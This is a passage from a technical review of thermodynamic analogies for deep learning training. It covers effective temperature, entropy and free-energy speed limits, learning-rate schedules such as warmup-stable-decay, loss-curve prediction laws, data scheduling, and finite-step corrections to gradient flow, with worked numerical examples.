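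The experiment tests less than the paper's title suggests, because the researchers define T as the slope of U against S that makes the free energy, U − TS, smallest. They could only check whether such a T exists and whether it rises with the learning rate. These two checks are almost the same. The slope gives a minimum only if the curve of U against S bends upwards, in which case the slope rises with S. Since S rises with the learning rate, T does too.

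This method also can't detect persistent currents. In the two-weight example with correlated noise, the average loss is T and the entropy is log T plus a constant, so dU/dS is exactly T. The method would therefore give a well-defined temperature even though the runs keep circulating. If the noise were stronger in one weight, the method would give the average of two different temperatures.

The entropy estimate is also limited because each set of 1,000 vectors comes from one stretch of a single run, so it misses any differences between runs that settled in separate regions. It therefore describes the spread of one run's parameters, which matches the spread of the run distribution only if a single run eventually visits all the regions that different runs do.

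### Weight decay as pressure

A second study goes further with the analogy. Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics...*, let the length r of the weight vector vary and add weight decay of strength λ. With normalisation layers, gradients are perpendicular to the weight vector and shrink like 1/r. For d weights and uniform noise of variance σ² at r = 1, the noise adds about η²σ²(d − 1)/r² to r² at each step, while weight decay removes about 2ηλr². The two balance when

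r⁴ = ησ²(d − 1) / (2λ)

Now call λ the pressure p, r²/2 the volume V, and ησ²/(2r²) the temperature T. The balance becomes

pV = RT, with R = (d − 1)/2

which is the ideal gas law. With uniform noise, the direction of the weight vector also settles into a Gibbs distribution at this temperature. Even in this idealised model, the learning rate alone does not set the temperature. Since r grows with η, T is proportional to √(ηλ), so quadrupling the learning rate only doubles the temperature, and stronger weight decay raises it too.

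The researchers tested the analogy on a thin residual network with 43,692 weights, trained for a million steps on CIFAR-10 at many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. The ideal gas law requires the noise strength σ² to be constant, but it varied. When they used its measured value, the formula predicted r well except at large learning rates and strong weight decay. The temperature usually rose with the learning rate, but at λ = 0.1 it fell as the learning rate rose from 0.1 to about 0.3. They could not test directly whether the network minimised a free energy, because Φ replaces the loss when the noise is uneven, and nobody has a formula for Φ in a network like this.

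Their most accurate result concerns how entropy responds to the two settings. Thermodynamics predicts

∂S/∂log η − ∂S/∂log λ = (d − 1)/2

and the measurements agreed within about 3%. Itin shows, however, that this relation doesn't require equilibrium. Multiply all the weights by c, the learning rate by c² and the weight decay by 1/c². The gradient shrinks by a factor of c, so one SGD step becomes

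(1 − ηλ)cw − c²η(g/c) = c[(1 − ηλ)w − ηg]

which is the old step multiplied by c. The whole run therefore stays the same apart from its scale. On a sphere with d − 1 dimensions, stretching every distance by c raises the entropy by (d − 1) log c. The change in settings raises log η by 2 log c and lowers log λ by the same amount, and the predicted relation follows. It holds for any noise, including noise that causes persistent currents. The 3% agreement is thus good evidence for the scale symmetry and the entropy estimates, but not for thermal equilibrium.

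### Whether the learning rate is a temperature

Ziyin, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms*, warn against treating the learning rate as a temperature at all. One objection is that a temperature should affect only the noise, but the learning rate also multiplies the drift. Whether this objection holds depends on how we measure time. Doubling the learning rate doubles the drift per step, but the drift per unit of intrinsic time remains −∇L and only the noise grows.

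Their other objection is that a larger learning rate can reduce fluctuations. They trained a two-layer transformer with the Adam optimizer to reverse sequences of 16 tokens, with 5% of the target tokens replaced at random. After 1,000 steps they either raised or lowered the learning rate by a factor of five. The transformer's updates fluctuated less at the higher rate, whereas the updates of a perceptron, a simple linear model, fluctuated more.

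Ziyin and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of available minima. A linear model has only one, so larger steps only make its parameters fluctuate more around it. A transformer has many minima and flat directions, so larger steps can move its parameters to a region where the updates are smaller.

The experiment refutes the idea that temperature is simply the amount of jitter in the updates, but it does not rule out thermal equilibrium, because a Gibbs distribution can behave the same way. In a bowl with curvature h, the weight has variance T/h and the gradient has mean square Th. If raising T fivefold moves the runs to a valley with a tenth of the curvature, the mean squared gradient halves while the variance of the weights grows 50-fold. Entropy can therefore rise with the learning rate, as it did in the convolutional networks, while the updates become smaller.

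A stronger objection is that the strength of minibatch noise varies with the weights, whereas thermal noise should be equally strong everywhere. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) counts a noise source as a temperature only if it has the same strength in every direction and at every point, so that the usual formulas for escape over barriers apply. In its language models, the power of SGD noise differed by a factor of 2.5 between the two kinds of state it compares, and the noise from dropout differed by a factor of 72. Raising the learning rate gave no net help in crossing barriers, although a higher temperature should. According to the paper, effective temperatures can be defined for SGD, but none of them can serve as the temperature in the theory of escape.

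### Four measures of irreversibility

Finite steps make training irreversible even without minibatch noise. For example, with loss θ²/2 and a learning rate of 0.1, one gradient descent step moves a weight from θ = 1 to 0.9. A second step with the sign of the learning rate reversed moves it to 0.99, which is 0.01 short of its starting point. Gradient flow run backwards would return it to exactly 1.

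Ziyin and colleagues compare this measure with three others. Physicists usually define the entropy production of a path as the average logarithm of how much more likely the path is than its reverse. Plain SGD usually can't make the reverse step, so this quantity is infinite. Ziyin and colleagues therefore add a little artificial noise to each step. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, the step from 1 to 0.9 in the example is about e¹⁸⁰ times as likely as a step back. This number has no physical meaning, because halving the standard deviation would quadruple the exponent. Multiplying the exponent by the variance of the noise removes this dependence on the noise level.

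The two remaining measures are the mismatch between a discrete step and gradient flow, and the correction needed to split each step into ever smaller ones that end in the same place. To leading order in the learning rate, all four measures depend on the same quantity,

(η/4) |U|²

where U is the update direction, which is the gradient in plain gradient descent. In experiments with SGD, the four measures agreed at small learning rates and diverged at larger ones.

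Ziyin and colleagues conclude that training favours paths with low entropy production. In this setting, that means training favours smaller updates, which is a known effect of finite step sizes. This tendency also depends on how the network is parameterized, because changing the units of some weights changes |U|² without changing the function the network computes.

### Free energy sets a speed limit

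A different definition of entropy production comes from the Wasserstein description. Suppose that the noise is uniform and that neither the loss nor the temperature T changes during training. (A changing temperature adds a term.) The run distribution then follows the Wasserstein gradient flow of the free energy F = E[L] − TH, so F falls at the rate ∫ ρ|v|² dθ, where v = −∇(L + T log ρ). Over a period of length τ, the drop in free energy is therefore

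F(0) − F(τ) = ∫₀^τ ∫ ρ|v|² dθ ds

This is the dissipation identity. The right-hand side is a transport cost, the average squared speed added up over time.

The Benamou–Brenier result says that carrying one distribution to another in one unit of time costs at least W2². If the journey takes τ units instead, the speed falls by a factor of τ and its square by τ², while the journey lasts τ times as long. The minimum cost is then W2²/τ. Together with the identity, this gives the speed limit that Okanohara applies to learning:

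F(0) − F(τ) ≥ W2²/τ

*Speed Limits for Deep Learning* had already applied thermodynamic speed limits to the training of networks.

The Gaussian in a bowl, which starts with mean 2 and variance 1 at T = 0.1, provides a check. In the first unit of time, its free energy falls by about 2.04, from 2.36 to 0.31. The mean moves by 1.264 and the standard deviation by 0.529, so the minimum dissipation over that time is W2² = 1.264² + 0.529², or about 1.88. The actual dissipation is only 9% higher. Most of the excess comes from uneven speed, since the distribution starts at a speed of 2.19 and slows to 0.78, while the flow with the least dissipation would keep a steady 1.37.

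The bound weakens over longer periods. After ten units of time the free energy has fallen by 2.33, but the bound, W2²/τ, is only 0.45. The distribution did most of its moving early, so the extra time lowered the bound without changing the actual drop in free energy.

Training more slowly does not save free energy, because the drop depends only on where the distribution starts and ends. With a fixed loss and temperature, the flow also has only one speed. Reaching the same distribution in twice the time with a smaller drop in free energy would require changing the loss, the temperature or the rate at which weights respond to the gradient.

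The transport cost also differs from the other definitions of entropy production. In the Gaussian example, the transport cost is about 2.04, while the logarithm of the ratio between forward and reverse path probabilities is that cost divided by T, or about 20.4. For gradient flow without noise, the transport cost equals the drop in loss and the ratio of probabilities is infinite, but Ziyin's measures are zero because they vanish with the step size.

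### Continual learning and the growth of intelligence

The paper that introduced this speed limit used it to argue that training concentrates the run distribution, making it harder to move to a new task, and that this helps explain why networks struggle to keep learning. It also suggested, as a conceptual implication, that explosive growth in intelligence would require infinite time or almost no entropy production, unless the assumptions broke down. It reported no experiments on either claim.

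The entropy production in these arguments is a transport cost, and it has no fixed relation to physical heat. A computer chip gives off almost the same heat when it computes a gradient whether the weights then move by one unit or by a thousandth. The two are related in physical systems with thermal noise, and Blumenthal and colleagues describe how Wasserstein distance bounds the entropy that such systems produce in a finite time. *The thermodynamic freedom of a thermodynamic computer* (2026) applies this bound to a device that computes with thermal fluctuations and so has a physical temperature and heat. Gradually loading the input images brought the device to within about 40% of the bound without loss of accuracy.

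The distance also depends on the network's parameterization. Suppose training moves a ReLU neuron's incoming weight from 1 to 2 in every run and leaves its outgoing weight at 1, so W2² is 1. Multiplying the incoming weight by ten and dividing the outgoing weight by ten leaves the function unchanged at the start and end of training, but raises W2² to 100. The minimum entropy production for the same change in behaviour is therefore a hundred times as large.

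The bound also does not measure ability. A network that memorises random labels may move far and learn nothing useful, and a small change in the weights may greatly affect ability. The bound does not limit growth in calendar time either, because it is stated in intrinsic time. A computer twice as fast completes the same training path in half as many days, with the same transport cost.

In September 2026 Okanohara revised the second part of the theory and withdrew the general claim that dissipation leads to forgetting. The revision gives a counterexample in each direction. A distribution that slides away and returns has a transport cost above the minimum but never becomes more concentrated. A Gaussian that shrinks evenly towards its centre becomes more concentrated at exactly the minimum transport cost.

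Another example in the revision shows why the distance the weights must move is a poor guide to how hard continual learning is. Two weights x and z start at zero. The old task requires z = 0 and the new one requires x + z = 1, so x = 1 and z = 0 solves both. Suppose x moves by a times the input the learner applies. Solving both tasks perfectly over one unit of time then requires a squared input of 1/a². This is 1 when a = 1 and 4 when a = 1/2, although the squared distance to the solution is 1 in both cases. The input needed depends on how easily the available updates move the weights in the required direction, which can depend on the optimizer's memory of earlier training.

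Okanohara also ran a small pilot on a network with eight hidden neurons to test whether the expected effect of a single optimizer step predicts progress on a new task. Over 20 steps, the size of the gradient was a better predictor with all five random seeds. The pilot tested only a simple stand-in for the new theory, so it doesn't refute the theory. However, neither the old claims nor the new ones have experimental support yet.

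### Limits on how fast weights acquire information

Other speed limits concern the information the weights hold about the data. *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Learning* (2016) showed that, in feedforward networks whose weights undergo thermal fluctuations, the information learnt can't exceed the entropy produced in learning it.

Kobayashi and Dechant (2026), in *Speed limits for information acquisition in stochastic learning dynamics*, derive a limit for SGD. Suppose that some number z, such as the slope of a line, determines how the data arise. The Fisher information about z in the weights is

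E[(∂ log ρ(θ|z)/∂z)²]

where ρ(θ|z) is the run distribution for data with that value of z. The larger it is, the more precisely one could in principle estimate z from the trained weights.

After one step, the weights can't contain more Fisher information than they had before plus what the step itself carries. For Gaussian noise, a step can carry information in two ways. If the average gradient depends on z, it contributes at most

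E[(∂∇L/∂z)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (∂∇L/∂z)]

where Σ is the covariance of the minibatch gradient, so noise limits how much the average gradient can convey. The noise can also carry information, if its own covariance depends on z. The gain per step is at most the sum of these two contributions.

Kobayashi and Dechant first tested the bound by fitting a line through the origin, with the slope as the only trainable weight. Each batch had 100 examples, the inputs had variance 1, and the errors in the outputs had a standard deviation of 0.5. The gain in information peaked at about 400 per step after four units of intrinsic time, when it almost equalled the bound. A fresh batch contains 100/0.5² = 400 units of Fisher information about the slope, so at the peak each step added about as much information as the batch contained.

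They then fitted a sine wave with a fixed set of bell-shaped functions. The weights acquired information about the wave's amplitude, frequency and phase at different times. Directions in which the loss had greater curvature acquired information earlier, and each direction came close to its own bound at its peak. The bound on the total was looser because the peaks occurred at different times.

Fisher information avoids two problems with Wasserstein distance. It doesn't change when the weights are rescaled by fixed factors, and movement unrelated to z doesn't contribute to it. The bound therefore limits learning about a specified feature of the data, whereas Okanohara's limits movement of any kind. However, the tests cover only models that are linear in their weights. The formula also requires noise in every direction so that Σ has an inverse, and a network with more weights than training examples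 doesn't meet this requirement.

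## Learning-rate schedules as external driving

The speed limit on training assumes a constant temperature, but developers rarely keep the learning rate constant. They usually follow a learning-rate schedule that raises it over the first few thousand steps (warmup) and lowers it later. A schedule may change only how fast training moves along a fixed path, or it may change the objective that the distribution descends, which is external driving.

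### When a schedule only changes the speed

Gradient flow in intrinsic time, dθ/ds = −∇L, doesn't contain the schedule. A smaller learning rate only means more steps along the same path.

Some kinds of noise leave this unchanged. Suppose each step adds independent Gaussian noise of variance 2Tη to every weight. One unit of intrinsic time contains 1/η steps, so it adds a total variance of

(1/η) × 2Tη = 2T

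whatever the learning rate. Mei and colleagues include a schedule in their equation for the neuron distribution, both without noise and with added noise of this kind. In both cases the schedule multiplies the entire right-hand side, so it changes only the speed.

Minibatch noise of variance σ² instead adds η²σ² per step, or ησ² per unit of intrinsic time. The temperature, ησ²/2, therefore changes whenever the learning rate does. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression*, extend the SDE approximation to any schedule of learning rates η and batch sizes B:

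dθ = −∇L ds + √(η(s)/B(s)) Σ^(1/2) dW

where Σ is the noise covariance for a single example. The schedule has disappeared from the drift and remains only in the noise. Changing the batch size during training is therefore driving too.

Shi, Su and Jordan (2020), in *On Learning Rates and Schrödinger Operators*, simulated plain gradient descent, gradient descent with added noise, and SGD on a two-dimensional bowl. When they plotted the results against intrinsic time, the learning rate made almost no difference to the first two methods, but a smaller learning rate gave SGD a much lower final error.

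They also proved that the learning rate matters more when the loss has several valleys. If the gradient noise has variance 1, the run distribution then settles at a rate of about e^(−2H/η), where H depends only on the loss. With H = 0.1, halving η from 0.1 to 0.05 makes settling about seven times slower. A high learning rate early in training gives runs time to move between valleys before a lower one traps them. In a single strongly convex bowl, the settling rate per unit of intrinsic time doesn't depend on η.

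If the noise is uniform, a learning-rate schedule changes the run distribution's velocity only by replacing the constant T with T(s). The distribution still follows the gradient of an objective, but that objective now changes as T(s) changes.

### Free energy when the temperature changes

The free energy F = E[L] − TH can now change for two reasons: the distribution moves, or the temperature changes while the distribution stays where it is. Together they give

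dF/ds = −∫ ρ|v|² dθ − H(ρ) dT/ds

The first term is minus the entropy production, in the sense of a transport cost. The second is the effect of the schedule.

In the one-dimensional bowl, the second term explains why the free energy jumps to 0.047 when the temperature drops from 0.1 to 0.01. The settled runs have an entropy of 0.27, so the drop of 0.09 raises the free energy by 0.27 × 0.09, or about 0.024. The runs then gather more closely around the minimum, and the free energy falls to 0.014. This fall of 0.033 is the entropy production. Lowering the temperature gradually would end at the same free energy but produce less entropy, because the runs would stay closer to equilibrium.

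The sign of the schedule's term has no meaning by itself because it depends on the units of the weight. If we measured the weight in units ten times larger, the entropy before the cut would be about −2.0 instead of 0.27, and the same cut would lower the free energy by 0.18. Entropy production doesn't depend on the choice of units.

Part of the speed limit survives. Moving one distribution to another in intrinsic time τ still requires an entropy production of at least W2²/τ, because the bound relies only on the continuity equation. But entropy production no longer equals the drop in free energy, so the limit becomes

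F(0) − F(τ) − ∫₀^τ H (dT/ds) ds ≥ W2²/τ

Without the integral, the inequality can fail. Suppose the temperature in the bowl rises from 0.01 to 0.1 and the runs settle over ten units of time. They spread out, with W2² = 0.047, while the expected loss rises from 0.005 to 0.05 and the free energy from 0.014 to 0.023. The distribution moved even though neither quantity fell. The entropy production is 0.070, well above the minimum of 0.005. So a loss curve recorded under a changing learning rate doesn't limit how far the distribution moved.

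### A valley with a river

In *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain learning-rate schedules with a simple loss that has two directions, one across a steep valley and the other along a gently sloping river on the valley floor.

Let the valley have curvature 1 and the gradient noise variance 1. Each step multiplies the distance from the floor by 1 − η and adds a variance of η², so the variance V settles when

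V = (1 − η)²V + η²

This gives V ≈ η/2 and an average loss of about η/4 from the noise. Cutting η from 0.1 to 0.01 eventually lowers this noise loss from 0.025 to 0.0025. About 63% of this drop happens in the first 50 steps and 95% in the first 150. Each step also moves only a tenth as far along the river.

Now suppose that moving down the river lowers the loss by 0.0005 per unit of intrinsic time. A run that starts on the valley floor and lasts 1,000 steps gives these results:

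| Schedule | Drop along the river | Noise loss at the end | Net drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 throughout | 0.0500 | 0.0250 | 0.0250 |
| 0.01 throughout | 0.0050 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Linear decay from 0.1 to 0 throughout | 0.0250 | 0.0022 | 0.0228 |
| 0.1, then 0.01 for the last 200 steps | 0.0410 | 0.0029 | 0.0381 |
| 0.1, then linear decay to 0 over the last 200 steps | 0.0450 | 0.0050 | 0.0400 |

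The last schedule is the best of the five. Developers of large language models now often use it with warmup added, and call it warmup-stable-decay, or WSD. The high learning rate moves the weights far down the river but adds noise loss, which the final decay removes. In the example, the loss falls by 0.010 in the 200 steps before the decay begins and by 0.025 in the last 200, although progress along the river has slowed. Real loss curves under WSD show a similar sudden drop. The example doesn't explain warmup, which depends on how large a step the loss allows.

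Liu and colleagues also derive the decay schedule that reduces the noise loss as fast as possible. The schedule halves the learning rate immediately, then lowers it roughly in proportion to 1/(1 + t/20), where t is the number of steps since the decay began. Over the last 200 steps of the example, this reduces the noise loss to 0.0023. But the weights move less far down the river, and the net drop in loss is 0.0389, slightly smaller than with linear decay.

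If the width of the valley varies along the river, a schedule can also change the route the weights take. When the valley has curvature a(y) at position y, the noise adds (T/2) log a(y) to the height of the river. This pushes the weights towards wider parts of the valley, and a higher learning rate strengthens the push.

To look for this push, Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, with learning rates of 0.0003, 0.0006 and 0.0012. All runs ended at 0.0006 so that their noise losses would be similar. When plotted against the sum of the learning rates, the losses roughly coincided, though they were slightly lower for the smaller rates. In these short runs, the schedule mostly changed how fast the model moved along the river. The effect may be larger later in training.

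### How the final learning rate affects a language model

In a second experiment on GPT-2 small, Liu and colleagues tested whether noise loss is proportional to the learning rate. Each run had 2,000 steps of warmup, 7,000 steps at 0.0006, and 1,000 steps of decay to a final rate η_min. When η_min was not too small, the final loss on held-out text followed

loss = 3.145 + 110 η_min

so ending at 0.0001 instead of 0.0006 lowers it by 0.055. Below about 0.00005 the loss rose again. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the short decay phase, which gives the noise too little time to die down.

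The straight line agrees with the theory. Setting the theoretical slope equal to the measured one gives an estimate that about 5 million directions, or 4% of the total, are steep valleys. This estimate assumes that the theory is correct and doesn't test it. Also, the model was trained with Adam, which the calculation simplifies to an optimizer that uses only the sign of each gradient coordinate.

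### Predicting whole loss curves

Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, fit a formula for the loss at every step. Let S be the sum of all learning rates so far, and Sₖ the sum since step k. Their formula is

loss = L₀ + A S^(−α) − B Σₖ (ηₖ₋₁ − ηₖ) [1 − (1 + C ηₖ^(−γ) Sₖ)^(−β)]

The valley calculation gives something very similar. With noise variance σ² and a valley of curvature a, cutting the learning rate from ηₖ₋₁ to ηₖ lowers the noise loss by

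(σ²/4) (ηₖ₋₁ − ηₖ) [1 − e^(−2aSₖ)]

Steep valleys lose their excess noise quickly and shallow ones slowly, so a mixture of many valleys can replace the exponential with a power law. The flow accounts for some parts of the formula, and the rest comes from fitting:

| Part of the formula | What the flow explains | What comes from the data |
|---|---|---|
| A S^(−α) | Progress depends on the sum of the learning rates | The power law and the constants A and α |
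| B (ηₖ₋₁ − ηₖ) | The benefit of a cut is proportional to its size | B |
| Exponent β | The benefit arrives gradually as Sₖ grows | The range of curvatures, and hence β |
| ηₖ^(−γ) | Nothing | The entire factor |

Luo and colleagues prove a version of the law for SGD on a quadratic loss whose curvatures and noise follow certain power laws. That version lacks the factor ηₖ^(−γ). They suspect the factor appears because changing the learning rate also changes the curvature of a real network's loss, which cannot happen in a quadratic.

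They found the power law by training a model at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ for 8,000 steps and then cutting the rate to 9 × 10⁻⁵. The loss gradually fell below that of a run kept at the higher rate, by up to about 0.09 when the two runs were compared at equal sums of learning rates. The formula 0.13 × [1 − (1 + 0.21x)^(−0.15)], where x is the number of steps after the cut, fitted this gap well. An exponential curve fitted poorly because it levelled off too early.

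To test the full law, they fitted its seven constants to three runs, with constant, cosine and two-stage schedules. A cosine schedule lowers the learning rate along half a cosine wave. They then predicted the losses under schedules absent from the fit, including WSD and runs three times as long. The table compares the results with the momentum law, an earlier formula in which the benefit of a cut approaches its limit exponentially:

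| Model size | Average error, Multi-Power Law | Average error, momentum law |
|---|---|---|
| 25 million | 0.0039 | 0.0047 |
| 100 million | 0.0038 | 0.0068 |
| 400 million | 0.0053 | 0.0071 |

For comparison, runs of the smallest model with different seeds varied by about 0.001. The law also predicted the curves of a one-billion-parameter model over 72,000 steps from runs of 24,000 steps. It matched the published curve of a seven-billion-parameter model too, but this was not a prediction, because the law had been fitted to the whole curve. The law was somewhat less accurate at higher peak learning rates.

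The most demanding test used the law to design a schedule. A search over all non-increasing schedules for the lowest predicted loss produced a long constant phase followed by a decay roughly proportional to (1 − τ)^1.5, where τ is the fraction of the decay completed. In real training, this schedule beat cosine by more than 0.02 in loss. For the 400-million-parameter model, it also beat tuned WSD schedules, although the law was not fitted to any WSD runs. The law can therefore be used to improve schedules, even though its constants come from loss curves.

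### When to start lowering the learning rate

Li, Chen and colleagues derive a similar formula from the intrinsic-time equation instead of fitting it. Their model is kernel regression, in which the features stay fixed and training adjusts only their weights. The loss is quadratic, with curvature j^(−q) in direction j. A second exponent, r, describes the target, and a smaller r means a harder task.

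With fresh examples and a constant amount of noise in the labels, the excess loss at intrinsic time s is, up to constant factors,

s^(−r) + ∫₀ˢ K(s − z) η(z) dz, with K(u) ≈ u^(−(2 − 1/q))

plus a term for the limited size of the model. The first term is the part of the target still to be learned. The integral adds up the noise that entered at each earlier time z and has not yet faded. In a direction with curvature λ, noise of strength proportional to λ adds loss proportional to λ²e^(−2λu) after a further time u. Summing over all the curvatures gives K.

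In Liu and colleagues' picture, the noise is equally strong in every direction, so every direction contributes the same noise loss. In kernel regression, the noise is stronger in steep directions, so they contribute more. A formula that fits the total loss well can't show which picture is right.

The kernel calculation predicts that, with r = 0.5 and q = 4, the excess loss scales as the number of examples to the power −1/3 under the best constant learning rate and −1/2 under WSD. A hundredfold increase in data therefore reduces the excess by a factor of about 4.6 with a constant rate and 10 with WSD, ignoring constant factors. Li, Chen and colleagues also fitted their formula to language models with 0.1 to 1 billion parameters.

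Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws*, find the schedule that minimises the final loss in this model. Suppose first that the total intrinsic time is fixed at S and the run has N steps. The schedule must then minimise

∫₀^S K(S − s) η(s) ds subject to ∫₀^S ds/η(s) = N

The best learning rate is proportional to 1/√(K(S − s)), so it is high early on, when the noise still has time to fade, and low near the end. In terms of steps, it is proportional to u^(2q−1), where u is the fraction of steps left.

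The total intrinsic time then depends on the task's difficulty. If r is above 1 − 1/q, the model learns the target quickly, and the best schedule starts decaying immediately. If r is below 1 − 1/q, learning takes so much intrinsic time that the learning rate reaches the highest stable value. The best schedule stays there for most of the run and decays only at the end, as WSD does. With r = 0.5 and q = 4, the share of the run spent decaying falls by about 28% when the number of steps grows tenfold.

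If q = 1.25, the formula gives the exponent of 1.5 that Luo and colleagues found. This only weakly supports the formula, because nobody measured q separately for those language models, and any decay exponent above 1 corresponds to some allowed value of q. The exact shape of the decay also has little effect on how fast the loss falls with more data. Any final decay proportional to uᵖ gives the best possible rate if p is above q − 1 and the peak learning rate is tuned. Cosine decay (p = 2) therefore gives this rate for q below 3, and linear decay (p = 1) for q below 2.

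Li, Wang and colleagues tested how task difficulty affects the best length of decay in small networks. In a regression task, the best decay covered the last half of training for a jagged target and all of training for a smooth one. In an image network trained on CIFAR-100, the best decay covered 40% of the steps after warmup when the network had to distinguish all 100 classes, and all of those steps when it only had to separate animals from everything else. Both results are in the direction the theory predicts, although the image experiment had only three runs per setting and lasted five passes through the data.

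### An explanation that needs no temperature

Convex optimization theory also predicts the benefit of a final decay. Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, study an upper bound on the loss after N steps of SGD on a convex function. For a constant learning rate, the excess loss is at most

D²/(2ηN) + (ηG²/2)(1 + 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1))

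where D is the distance from the start to the solution and G limits the size of the gradients. The first term falls as intrinsic time accumulates, and the second is proportional to the learning rate, much like the river and noise terms.

The sum in the second term grows like log N. With the best constant rate, the bound for 100,000 steps is about 3.6 DG/√N, and the factor of 3.6 grows with N. If the learning rate decays linearly over the last 20% of training, the factor stays below about 3.1 for long runs. The bound also drops suddenly once the decay begins, as real loss curves do.

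This explanation doesn't require random noise. On the loss |x|, whose slope has size 1 everywhere except at the minimum, gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 ends up jumping back and forth across zero, with an average loss of 0.05. Cutting the learning rate to 0.01 lowers this to 0.005. The loss is again proportional to the learning rate, but there is no temperature. Schaipp and colleagues observed the sudden drop in a similar two-dimensional problem without noise.

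The straight line that Liu and colleagues fitted to GPT-2's final losses is therefore not proof of thermal noise. Varying the batch size at a fixed learning rate could help separate the explanations, because the loss due to noise should shrink as the batch grows, while bouncing caused by the shape of the loss would remain.

The convex bound also predicts that the best peak learning rate for linear decay throughout training is about twice the best rate for a schedule that decays only over the final 20% of training. In a language model with 124 million parameters, the ratio was almost exactly as predicted. Switching to linear decay throughout lowered the final loss from 2.966 to 2.954.

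In another experiment, Schaipp and colleagues doubled or quadrupled the length of training. They used the bound to choose a lower learning rate for the additional steps, 52.5% or 37.5% of the original. This lowered the loss by about 0.01, as much as training 6% or 7% longer would have.

Schaipp and colleagues can't yet explain why a bound for SGD on convex functions works for language models trained with Adam. The bound implies that linear decay from the start is the best schedule when the peak learning rate is tuned. When the peak is fixed, as it was in Luo and colleagues' work, the best schedule under the bound can instead be a constant phase followed by a decay, so the bound doesn't necessarily contradict their result.

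### Changing the data as well

Developers often change the training data during a run. They may train on general web text first and then introduce a smaller, more valuable collection, such as mathematical text. This is a second kind of external driving, because it changes the loss itself. If m is the share of mathematical text at intrinsic time s, the free energy gains an extra rate of change of

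(dm/ds) × E[L_math − L_web]

where L_math and L_web are the losses on the two kinds of text.

Changing the data during training also makes the learning-rate schedule matter in noiseless gradient flow. Developers decide which text the model sees at each step, and the learning rate determines how much intrinsic time that step represents. If the learning rate falls linearly to zero, for example, the last 10% of steps contain only 1% of the intrinsic time, so mathematical text saved for those steps would hardly move the weights.

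*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* tests this interaction in more than 250 runs. The larger experiments used a language model with 630 million parameters. After 200 billion tokens of web text, the model trained on another 21 billion tokens, of which 10%, 25% or 48% were mathematical text. Each comparison kept the amount of mathematical text fixed and varied only its timing.

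With a learning rate that decayed throughout this second phase, the loss on mathematical text was lowest when that text came early, mixed with web text. With a constant learning rate, the loss was lowest when all the mathematical text came at the end. The same reversal occurred in a three-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token.

Keeping the learning rate high when the mathematical text arrived and lowering it near the end worked better still. In all 19 comparisons of decay lengths, the best decay covered the last 10–40% of the period containing mathematical text. For the 630-million-parameter model, the best decay covered the last 40% if the text arrived all at once and the last 20% if its share grew gradually. The gradual schedule needed a period twice as long to use the same amount of mathematical text, so the two decays lasted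 about the same number of steps.

The paper's theoretical model treats training as SGD on a noisy quadratic loss. In this model, saving all the mathematical text for the end is optimal at a constant learning rate, but not always when the rate decays strongly. The best order may then be web text, followed by a mixture with a growing share of mathematics, and finally mathematics alone. The best decay lengths come from the experiments. They stayed the same when the mixture-of-experts model trained on code instead of mathematics, but differed between the two models tested.

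## Finite steps, Adam and Muon: where plain gradient flow fails

Measuring training by intrinsic time works only if individual steps are small. In the bowl L = θ²/2 with gradient noise of variance 1, the weight's variance V settles near η/2 when the learning rate is small. The exact value under SGD is

V = η/(2 − η)

The SDE approximation gives η/2 at every learning rate.

| Learning rate | Variance under SGD | Variance under the SDE |
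|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.053 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1.9 | 19 | 0.95 |
| 2 | Grows without limit | 1 |

At η = 2 training diverges, but the SDE still predicts a modest spread around the minimum.

*Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Liu, Ziyin and Ueda, 2021) solves the same problem for any number of weights. Its formula for the weights' covariance holds for any noise with finite covariance, Gaussian or not. According to the formula, finite steps also change the shape of the run distribution. Suppose the noise variance in each direction equals the curvature h, a common but crude model of minibatch noise. The SDE then predicts a weight variance of η/2 in every direction, but the true value is η/(2 − ηh), which grows with curvature. With η = 0.1, the true variance is 0.053 in a direction of curvature 1 and 0.2 in a direction of curvature 15.

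### The first correction to gradient flow

When steps are small but not negligible, a slightly different flow follows gradient descent more closely. To find it, add a correction ηf to the velocity:

dθ/ds = −∇L + ηf

Over a time η, this flow should end where one gradient descent step does, at θ − η∇L. If H is the matrix of second derivatives of L, the flow's acceleration is H∇L to leading order, so after time η the flow reaches

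θ − η∇L + η²f + (η²/2) H∇L

The last two terms must cancel, so f = −½ H∇L. Since the gradient of |∇L|² is 2H∇L, the corrected flow is

dθ/ds = −∇(L + (η/4)|∇L|²)

This is gradient flow on the loss plus a penalty on steep slopes. The penalty contains the same quantity that Ziyin and colleagues interpret as irreversibility. In the bowl with η = 0.1, the corrected flow multiplies the weight by 0.9003 per step, much closer to gradient descent's 0.9 than gradient flow's 0.905.

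The correction fails when the weight oscillates. With η = 1.9, gradient descent multiplies the weight by −0.9 at each step, so the weight jumps from one side of the bowl to the other and slowly approaches the bottom. The corrected flow multiplies it by about 0.025 over the same step. The flow can't change the weight's sign, because it would have to pass through the minimum, where its velocity is zero. With η = 2.5, gradient descent diverges, while the corrected flow converges faster than at η = 1.9.

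Extra terms in the expansion don't help. A flow θ′ = −rθ that matched gradient descent exactly in this bowl would need e^(−rη) = 1 − η, and no real r satisfies this when η is above 1. One proposed flow uses complex numbers to represent the oscillation, but Cohen, Damian and colleagues report in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) that it still can't track gradient descent over long periods. They also tested a flow with a squared-gradient penalty on neural networks. It was slightly more accurate than gradient flow while training was stable, but failed once the weights began to oscillate.

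### The edge of stability

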